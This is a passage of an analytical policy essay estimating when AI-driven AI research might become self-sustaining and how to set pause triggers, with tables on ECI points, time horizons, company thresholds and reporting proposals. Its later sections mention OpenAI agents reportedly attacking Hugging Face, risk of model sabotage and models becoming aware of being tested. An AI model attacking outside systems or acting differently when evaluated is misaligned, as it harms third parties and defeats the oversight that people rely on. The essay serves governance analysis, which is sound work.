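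Even these lower figures may be too high. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

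The survey may also understate what happens inside a leading AI company, because more than a third of the respondents were academics or doctoral students and the public had no access to Mythos Preview. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample isn't representative.

Experiments would be more reliable than surveys, but they have become harder to run. METR repeated its trial in late 2025 with 57 developers. Tadepalli doesn't use the data because, according to METR, the developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and reported their time unreliably. In February, METR (2026) proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. The cost may keep rising as AI improves, because the extra effort of working without it will grow.

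Research speeds up less than its staff do, because it needs experiments as well as people. Redwood Research assumes that research effort rises with staff speed to the power 0.55 and with experimental compute to the power 0.45. If staff work four times as fast with the same compute, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. The table shows several estimates of the productivity gain per ECI point, averaged over the same 16 points, with and without this correction. Its entries are in natural logarithms, which are close to percentages when small (0.05 is about 5%).

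| Gain in staff productivity | Source | Rise in effort per ECI point, uncorrected | Rise per point, corrected for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Anthropic's poll | 0.087 | 0.048 |
| 2-fold | METR's survey, upper figure | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| 1.55-fold | Redwood Research's guess | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| 1.4-fold | METR's survey, lower figure | 0.021 | 0.012 |

The required value at r = 1 is 0.154. Every entry is below that, and all except the uncorrected fourfold figure are less than a third of it.

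Anthropic seems to think that a fourfold gain has little effect on overall progress. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of AI progress would require productivity gains about ten times as large as those Anthropic observes. Redwood Research thinks a 5.3-fold increase in staff speed would be enough, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about an eightfold increase. The disagreement may only mean that the poll measured a general impression of usefulness rather than a multiplier suitable for a formula.

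### What spending on AI researchers implies

Research budgets give another estimate of the response. Cunningham and colleagues infer from older studies that one ECI point is worth about 15–30% more copies of a model. Multiplying that percentage by inference compute's share of research spending gives the rise in research effort per point. At r = 1, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers if a point is worth 30% more copies, and practically all of it if a point is worth 15%.

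As one clue to that share, Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't exceed 100%, so it was at most 1% at the beginning of the year. By this method, one ECI point would have raised research effort by no more than 0.3% at that time. If the share had reached a tenth of the whole research budget by July, the figure would be 1.5–3%, still far below 15%.

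This method probably gives too low an answer for a company in OpenAI's position. It assumes that the company already spends the right amount on AI researchers, but a 100-fold increase in six months suggests that OpenAI had been spending too little or that its models had suddenly become much more useful. The rapid growth also casts doubt on the assumption that r is 1. If AI researchers now make up a significant part of research effort, effort is growing much faster than threefold a year. Since r is efficiency growth divided by effort growth, r would then be lower unless efficiency growth has also sped up.

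### Signs that the response is rising

Cunningham and colleagues think research effort is probably becoming more responsive to capability. They cite Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers at making research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. The lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day also rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though the extra code is not necessarily valuable. AI systems were also completing a fast-growing share of Anthropic's research work with little supervision, and that share had reached 26% by August.

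In June, Anthropic judged that its newer model Mythos 5 was still "well below" its human engineers at AI research and that the model's abilities were on the expected trend. The results of METR's outside tests were consistent with this.

Chan and colleagues wrote in September that gains from newer systems were "likely approaching" the threshold. They cite the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their claim shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

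### How the required gain depends on r

The calibration uses a single value of r, although published estimates differ widely. The table shows how the required gain changes with r if the response of capability to efficiency stays at 6.5. Its lowest and highest values of r are the ends of Tadepalli's 95% interval for returns to efficiency. The calculations in the rest of this section are illustrative arithmetic on published inputs, and none of the sources reports the results.

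| r | Basis | Required rise in effort per ECI point | Productivity gain over 16 points with this average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Tadepalli, low end | 0.34 | about 240-fold |
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 0.19 | 19-fold |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 0.15 | 12-fold |
| 1.89 | Language models, counting authors of papers | 0.08 | 3.7-fold |
| 2.52 | Tadepalli, high end | 0.06 | 2.7-fold |

If research effort rose fourfold over the 16 points, AI research has already met the condition at an r of 1.89 or 2.52. If the staff became four times as productive but research effort rose only 2.15-fold, AI research hasn't met the condition at any of these values of r. The poll of 130 people is therefore compatible both with a loop that has been sustaining itself for some time and with one that is still far too weak to do so.

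The response of 6.5 is also uncertain. It is based on the assumption that better algorithms are as good as more chips. If many algorithms work well only on larger computers, a gain in efficiency on fixed chips would raise capability by less. Halving the response to 3.25 would double every value in the third column.

### Why the average can miss the crossing

An average over 16 points doesn't show how strong the response is now. If the early models hardly helped and the latest ones help a great deal, most of the gain came recently, and the current response is well above 9% per point.

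Suppose the response was zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and has risen in a straight line since. Let x be the number of ECI points above that model. We can then find the crossing in three steps:

1. The response at x is b × x, where b is a constant. The total gain in effort over 16 points, in logarithms, is the area under this line, or b × 16² / 2 = 128b.
2. For a fourfold gain, 128b equals ln 4, or 1.39, so b is 0.0108.
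3. The response reaches the required 0.154 when x is 0.154 / 0.0108, or about 14 points.

Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it would already be past the crossing. Its response would be 0.173, twice the average and slightly above the required value. This estimate uses the same data as the published calibration. If effort only doubled, b is half as large and the crossing is 28 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 12 above Opus 4.8.

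The next table repeats the calculation for the other values of r. Each entry is the number of ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the crossing.

| r | Effort rose fourfold | Effort rose twofold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 32 | 63 |
| 0.83 | 17 | 34 |
| 1 | 14 | 28 |
| 1.89 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 2.52 | 5.6 | 11 |

The crossing could therefore be anywhere from about 6 to 63 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At 15 points a year from February 2025, it would have come in the summer of 2025 at the low end and would come in the spring of 2029 at the high end. METR's lowest survey figure, a 1.4-fold rise in effort, would put the crossing 130 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an r of 0.45.

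### How much depends on the straight line

Nobody has measured the shape of the response, and other shapes give very different ranges. If it rises with the square of x, so that recent models matter even more, the crossing lies between about 8 and 26 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the same values of r and the same two gains. Models would take a little over a year to cover those 18 points. If the response is constant, it never reaches the required value at r = 1, so there is no crossing.

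METR's survey gives some reason to doubt that the response is rising at all. When asked the same question about each date, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. Productivity would then rise by a factor of 1.54 in the first year and 1.25 in the second. If the ECI keeps rising at a steady pace, the response per point would fall by about half, which is the opposite of the straight-line assumption. Forecasts like these are weak evidence, though, because people are poor judges even of how much AI helps them now.

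The upper end of the range isn't realistic either. By the time the straight line reaches 63 points, AI would have raised research effort nearly 50,000-fold, and it would probably have taken over all research long before that. Once it has, each 1% gain in efficiency raises effort by exactly 1% in the standard model, but at an r of 0.45, progress accelerates only if effort rises by at least 2.2% for each 1% gain. Even if an ECI point is worth 30% more copies, effort would rise by only about 2%. At an r of 0.45, AI research would therefore more likely never sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips.

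If r is 0.83, effort would have to rise by 1.2% for each 1% gain in efficiency for the feedback to sustain itself. That is possible if a model one ECI point better is worth 30% more copies, but not if it is worth only 15% more. A low r therefore makes it uncertain whether a crossing level exists.

### The same exercise on the time-horizon scale

A rule might use METR's time horizon instead of the ECI. The crossing then depends on r and on Tadepalli's k, which describes how quickly the share of research that only people can do shrinks as the horizon lengthens. The calculation combines his curve with the earlier Cobb–Douglas illustration:

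1. In that illustration, progress accelerates by itself when AI systems supply a share 1/r of research effort. If we treat this as a share of tasks, people are left with 1 − 1/r, or (r−1)/r.
2. Let H be the horizon at which AI systems can do 26% of the work and people have to do the other 74%. In Tadepalli's model, the human share at a longer horizon h is 0.74 × (h/H)^(−k).
3. Setting the two human shares equal gives the crossing horizon, H × (0.74 × r/(r−1))^(1/k).

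As r falls towards one, r/(r−1) grows without limit, and so does the crossing horizon. The table gives the crossing horizon as a multiple of H for three values of k, which Tadepalli estimated from different sets of tasks.

| r | k = 0.52 | k = 1.31 | k = 1.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | none | none |
| 1.01 | 4,000 | 27 | 10 |
| 1.07 | 106 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| 1.2 | 18 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 1.89 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
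| 2.52 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Tadepalli's central estimate of r, the returns to efficiency, is 1.07, which is in the part of the table where small errors change the crossing horizon most. With k at 1.31, lowering r from 1.07 to 1.01 makes the horizon about four times as long, and lowering it to 1 removes the crossing. In 44% of his simulated draws, r is 1 or lower, so there would be no crossing horizon.

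The crossing varies about 95-fold across the three values of k, between an r of 1.07 and an r of 2.52. That is 6.6 doublings of the time horizon, which would take about two years and four months at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days since 2023.

Turning the multiples into hours requires a value for H, which is four hours on METR's tasks because tasks longer than that make up 74% of the total working time. Anthropic's 26% in August suggests a much longer horizon, since METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours and Anthropic had newer models by then. With an r of 1.2 and a k of 1.31, the crossing would come at a horizon of about 12 hours based on METR's tasks and at 50 hours or more based on Anthropic's figure. A rule set at 12 hours would already have taken effect, since METR measured roughly that for Claude Opus 4.6.

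Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide to AI research, because it weights each kind of work by the time Anthropic's staff spend on it. But it measures what AI systems did, whereas H refers to what they could do. If they could already have done more than 26% of the work, H is shorter than the horizon they had in August.

Other assumptions could move the crossing in either direction. If a project's steps have to happen in order, as in the earlier example, AI systems that work ten times as fast as people have to do 98% of the tasks instead of 83% when r = 1.2. With k at 1.31, this makes the crossing horizon about five times as long. The calculation also ignores the feedback from automating new tasks, which would bring the crossing forward, and it extends Tadepalli's curve far beyond the longest task in his data.

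The two scales give different results when r is below one because the calculations treat better models differently. On the ECI scale, the straight line means that research effort responds ever more strongly to capability, so the response always reaches the required value eventually. On the time-horizon scale, the response is limited because AI systems can't do more than all of the tasks, and being better than people at a task brings no extra benefit.

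Even an exact value of r would leave a wide range on both scales. At r = 1, the crossing on the ECI scale is either 14 or 28 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, depending on how much AI has helped so far. At r = 1.2, the crossing horizon varies eightfold with k, a difference of three doublings, or about 13 months. Anthropic could narrow this second range by publishing automation ratings and task lengths for each category of its research work. Researchers could then estimate k from actual AI research instead of METR's tests.

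## Setting a trigger when the level is uncertain

The plausible levels for the crossing span dozens of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so any number chosen as the trigger will almost certainly be wrong, and the pause will begin too early or too late. The best choice depends both on where the crossing probably lies and on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

### The cost of pausing too early or too late

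Suppose that each ECI point by which a pause comes too early costs one unit of harm, and that each point by which it comes too late costs nine. (Both costs are invented.) We can find the best level by considering what happens if we raise the trigger slightly:

1. If the crossing lies above the trigger, the pause becomes less premature, which saves one unit per point.
2. If the crossing lies below the trigger, the pause comes even later, which costs nine units per point.
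3. Let F be the probability that the crossing lies below the trigger. On average, raising the trigger saves 1 × (1 − F) per point and costs 9 × F.
4. Raising it is worthwhile until the two are equal. This happens when 1 − F = 9F, so F = 0.1.

The best trigger is therefore at the 10th percentile of the possible crossing levels, where the chance of pausing too late is 10%. If pausing too late were only three times as bad as pausing too early, the best trigger would be at the 25th percentile. If it were 99 times as bad, the best trigger would be at the 1st percentile.

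The table applies this to a simple case in which the crossing is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 50 points above the best current model.

| Trigger, in points above the best current model | Average points too early | Average points too late | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 (10th percentile) | 20.3 | 0.3 | 22.5 |
| 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.6 | 28.1 |
| 25 (median) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 62.5 |

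Setting the trigger at the median leads to almost three times the expected loss of setting it at the 10th percentile. Pausing immediately leads to only 11% more expected loss than the best choice. When triggering too late is much worse than triggering too early, it matters little which low level we pick, but picking a high one greatly increases the expected loss.

The calculation depends most on the low end of the distribution, which is hard to estimate. Some of the earlier calculations put the crossing below the capability level of today's models. Anyone who accepts the nine-to-one ratio and thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the crossing has already happened should want a pause now rather than a trigger for later.

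In practice, the harm from setting the trigger too high or too low is probably not proportional to the size of the error. Capabilities improve faster after the crossing, so the tenth point of lateness may be more dangerous than the first and leave less time to react, which is a reason to set the trigger lower. But a pause that starts far too early might lose public support and collapse before AI systems reach the crossing, and so achieve nothing.

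### When there may be no crossing

The calculation fails if AI research might never sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. This is a serious possibility, since both conditions for self-sustaining acceleration held in only 49% of Tadepalli's simulated draws. Without a crossing, we can't count how many points too early a pause is. If we treat the crossing as infinitely far away, every trigger has an infinite expected loss, so we can't use the totals to choose between triggers.

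We have to decide what a pause costs in a world without a crossing, and the answer changes the best trigger. Let p be the probability that there is no crossing:

- Suppose an unnecessary pause costs the same at whatever level it begins, for example because it always ends after a year. Then p has no effect on where the trigger should be. It stays at the 10th percentile of the levels that are possible if a crossing exists, which is 5 points in the example.
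- Suppose instead that each point of delay still saves one unit, for example because the pause would be permanent. Then the best trigger is at the percentile 10% / (1 − p). If p is 50%, this is the 20th percentile, or 10 points. If p is above 90%, it is better never to pause.

When an unnecessary pause causes a fixed loss, we also have to decide whether to have a trigger at all. Suppose that loss is 30 units, and having no trigger causes a loss of 200 units if a crossing exists. If the probability p that no crossing exists is 50%, a trigger at 5 points has an expected loss of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 22.5, or about 26 units, compared with 100 for no trigger. The trigger is worth having unless p is above about 86%.

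A trigger is much easier to defend if the pause has an end date or a clear condition for lifting it, because this limits the harm from a false alarm. Researchers could use the pause to test how much compute their experiments need, which doesn't require a more capable model. An end date would also limit the harm from pausing in response to a temporary acceleration that would have died out on its own.

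### How long it takes for progress to become very fast

How much lateness costs depends on how quickly AI progress speeds up. For an r of 1.2 to 1.9 and no other bottlenecks, Chan and colleagues expect a tenfold pace within about a year and a half of full automation. Their supplementary material shows that the calculation uses a single set of values and doesn't cover the whole range. It averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.39. It then has three steps:

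1. λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last.
2. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double log₂(10) / 0.39 = 8.5 times, which they round up to nine.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the rate from software improvements alone. All nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

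The value of λ is unusually high. A λ above one means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, whereas many models, including Tadepalli's, assume that researchers get in each other's way. The next table repeats the calculation with other values, again starting with a doubling that takes 4.5 months. Only the 17-month figure is a published result.

| r | Months to a tenfold pace, λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.4 |
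|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 72 | 37 | 27 |
| 1.39 | 44 | 23 | 17 |
| 1.9 | 27 | 14 | 11 |

The time available could therefore be from 11 months to six years. It could also be much shorter, because the calculation assumes that progress is no faster at full automation than it is today. Davidson and Houlden expect a sudden jump at that point, with a median estimate of eightfold, which would provide most of the tenfold increase at once. But the calculation only counts time from full automation. If the crossing comes earlier, while people still do part of the research, the time between the two would be added.

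With Chan and colleagues' values, the pace takes nine and a half months to double, then less than eight more to reach ten times its starting value. If a government waited for an obvious acceleration, over half of the 17 months would have passed.

The trigger also has to be set lower to allow for any delay in starting the pause. If the best score rises by about 15 ECI points a year and a pause takes six months to bring into force, the trigger has to be 7 or 8 points lower. Anthropic (2023) included a similar margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer", in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling risks from its own models. A year later, Anthropic conceded that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. It also extended the time between tests from three months to six to avoid rushing them. At the current pace, scores could rise another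 7 or 8 points before a test detects that a model has passed the trigger.

### What the companies' own thresholds measure

Three leading companies have thresholds for AI research in their safety policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The Google DeepMind rows in the table describe the 2025 version.

| Threshold | Condition | What it names |
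|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earlier policy | AI can fully automate entry-level AI research | Degree of automation |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | AI doubles the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with 2018–2024 | Speed |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI does research better than human scientists, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Capability or speed |
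| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Degree of automation |

None of these thresholds marks the point at which feedback becomes self-sustaining. A one-off jump in research effort could meet Anthropic's speed condition without a self-sustaining loop, and a loop only slightly above the critical value could run for years before meeting that condition.

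In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its condition meant a doubling in the pace of progress in overall capabilities, not in researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. Its staff had just reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, so if the condition had referred to productivity, Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold.

The earlier threshold, automating entry-level research, was also hard to apply. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it, but wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was "increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic therefore publishes reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, whether or not they meet the threshold.

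OpenAI doesn't release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The speed condition for Critical would take effect late. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the framework, calculates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before then, which would take about seven months at a fivefold pace. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace reaches fivefold about 15 months after full automation. If "several months" means three, the pace would be more than 20 times what it was at the start by the time OpenAI could confirm that the condition held. The capability condition might take effect sooner, since meeting either condition is enough to reach Critical.

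The critique also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation precisely enough to measure, and that self-improvement was the only category in its GPT-5.5 safety report with no outside evaluators. It proposes a true level trigger, under which development would stop when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. But two months of work is more than 300 hours, and METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. This trigger might also be too late, because in the earlier illustration with r at 1.2, the crossing could come at as little as 50 hours.

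OpenAI's wording may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, but OpenAI was still applying the existing version in September.

Google DeepMind's automation threshold comes closest to full automation, but AI research could become self-sustaining before that point or not at all.

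### The case for and against a level trigger

The main advantage of a level trigger is that someone can test a model before the company uses it for research. The model's effect on the pace of progress becomes visible only after the company starts using it. If the trigger is low enough, a pause can begin before progress accelerates. Companies also know the condition in advance and can prepare for it.

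The cost calculation shows that uncertainty about where the crossing is, by itself, favours setting a lower trigger rather than none. Critics can still say that nobody knows where the crossing is, which is a good reason to doubt any exact number. Their objection is stronger if they doubt that there is a crossing at all, because lowering the trigger can't resolve that doubt.

A harder problem is that the capability level at which feedback becomes self-sustaining also depends on a company's chips and tools, so no single trigger suits every company. A regulator could set the trigger for the company with the most compute and test each model with the best tools available, but smaller companies would then have to pause earlier than necessary. A rule based on both a model's capability and the inference compute a company uses for research would be fairer, but would require data that companies don't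 publish.

Companies also have an incentive to get low scores. They can do so without cheating, by making little effort to get the best out of a model during testing. Anthropic found that some of its own tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. A company facing an expensive pause would have less reason to look for such mistakes. Models may add to the problem. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects them to become more aware of when they are being tested.

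Outside testers with full access would help, but they also need a clear definition of the threshold. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was treating its newest model as High risk for cybersecurity. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argues that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another interviewee thought a Critical rating might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system. OpenAI first rated a model Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*. If experts disagree about an attack that has already happened, they will probably disagree more about whether AI can do "most" research.

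### Prediction error as a measure of capability

One response to low scores is to use a metric that is hard to worsen without also worsening the product. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity and reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. At about 0.76, a model began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

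He lists several weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Developers use different test data, so their values aren't comparable. Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements made after the initial training, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increased what models can do. Some text is unpredictable, so there is a lowest possible value, but nobody knows what it is. If the limit is 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error, but if the limit is 0.65, it removes two-thirds. A threshold of 0.70 could therefore be a moderate step or a very large one.

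The second weakness is the most serious for a trigger at the crossing. Better reasoning or tools could make AI systems much more useful for research without changing their perplexity. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity values, because OpenAI calculates them with internal code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR staff member who doubts that it is exactly the right measure for pacing but prefers it to compute alone, which doesn't capture efficiency gains.

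### Several triggers instead of one

A single trigger requires one decision about a very expensive action, whereas staged triggers spread that decision over several capability levels, with stricter requirements at each. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing. Pachocki's example of such monitoring is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

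Amodei's legislative proposal contains a similar idea. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that his fifth principle would allow blocking the training or use of a model whose capabilities exceed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Some companies already review models internally in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before its release.

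Each stage's trigger depends on how the harm from starting too early compares with the harm from starting too late. Reporting requirements do little harm if they begin too early, so if beginning too late is 99 times as harmful, they should begin at the 1st percentile of the possible crossing levels. A halt to training does far more harm if it begins too early, so it might belong at the 10th or 25th percentile. If the crossing is equally likely anywhere from 0 to 50 points above current models, these percentiles are 0.5, 5 and 12.5 points above them.

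Stages also make a false alarm less disruptive, because a company with good safeguards can continue. But staging works only if safety research and the reviews keep up. If thresholds are 5 ECI points apart, a developer reaches a new one every four months at today's pace. At ten times the pace, it would reach one every 12 days. Neither proposal gives values for the thresholds, and OpenAI leaves open who would enforce them.

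### Reporting what happens inside the companies

Better data would reduce the expected loss from any trigger. In the simple example, the best trigger has an expected loss of 22.5 units when the crossing could lie anywhere in a range of 50 points. If new data halved the range, the expected loss would also fall by half.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider standardised reporting of research indicators to regulators and outside auditors. According to them, existing rules either don't adequately cover AI systems that companies use internally or don't specify what to report. They group the information by its purpose:

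- To judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, companies would report evidence on bottlenecks and on returns to research, including how they divide their research spending.
- To detect when one begins, they would report the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of improvements in algorithmic efficiency.
- To assess the risk of losing control, they would report how they oversee AI systems, where they use them in important research decisions, how they decide to expand that use, and what incidents occur.

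Reporting alone depends on companies telling the truth, so Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent evaluators examine models before internal use, or work permanently inside some companies. They compare this with American banking and nuclear regulation. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are based at power plants. They also want procedures for pausing particular AI research workloads in data centres, so that a government could respond without stopping everything a company does.

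Determining r from new data could take years, but some indicators would be useful much sooner. A regulator could start with the rate of efficiency progress, the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. Companies would have to measure it on the models they use for research, since public prices may not reflect what those models cost to run.

### Tadepalli's cap on efficiency

Tadepalli proposes a limit that can be set without knowing the crossing level. In his model, self-sustaining acceleration needs high enough returns to both capability and efficiency, so keeping either at or below 1 would prevent it. Efficiency is the easier target because, at his central estimates, its returns would have to fall by about 6%, from 1.07 to 1, while the returns to capability would have to fall by 71%, from 3.45 to 1.

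The smaller cut would slow efficiency gains from about 2.5-fold to 2.4-fold a year if research staff kept growing at the recent rate. AI systems could still learn new tasks, and AI progress would continue without accelerating indefinitely. With a cut this small, the cap seems far less restrictive than a pause. The necessary cut rises to 60% at the top of Tadepalli's 95% interval, where the returns are 2.52. At the bottom of the interval, the returns are already below one, so the cap would achieve nothing.

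It would also be hard to enforce. A company can't choose its returns, which are how much progress a given amount of research brings. Once researchers find a way to make models cheaper to run, a regulator can't easily stop them from using it, and customers benefit from cheaper models. A more practical version might limit inference compute. In Tadepalli's model, the supply of AI labour is efficiency multiplied by compute, so a company whose models became twice as efficient could offset the gain by using half as many chips for AI research.

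Even a well-enforced cap might fail if the model is wrong. Tadepalli's definition of efficiency includes the quality of the work, which a rule based only on running costs would miss. He also warns that his model can't describe a world in which AI systems do all the research.

### Acting on the observed pace

Regulators could avoid capability scales and act when AI progress speeds up, as Anthropic's 2026 threshold does. This responds directly to what people fear, wherever the self-sustaining level lies, and it also covers dangerous speed-ups that aren't self-sustaining. But pace is a noisy measure, and it gives little warning. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace goes from doubled to tenfold in less than eight months. Measuring the pace also doesn't show what caused a speed-up. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's models improved at predicting text much faster in 2026 than before,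 and that the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation. If that is right, a rule based on pace alone could have stopped development over an acceleration that came mostly from money and people. A pace trigger is therefore more useful as a backup, in case a level trigger turns out to be too high, than as a replacement.
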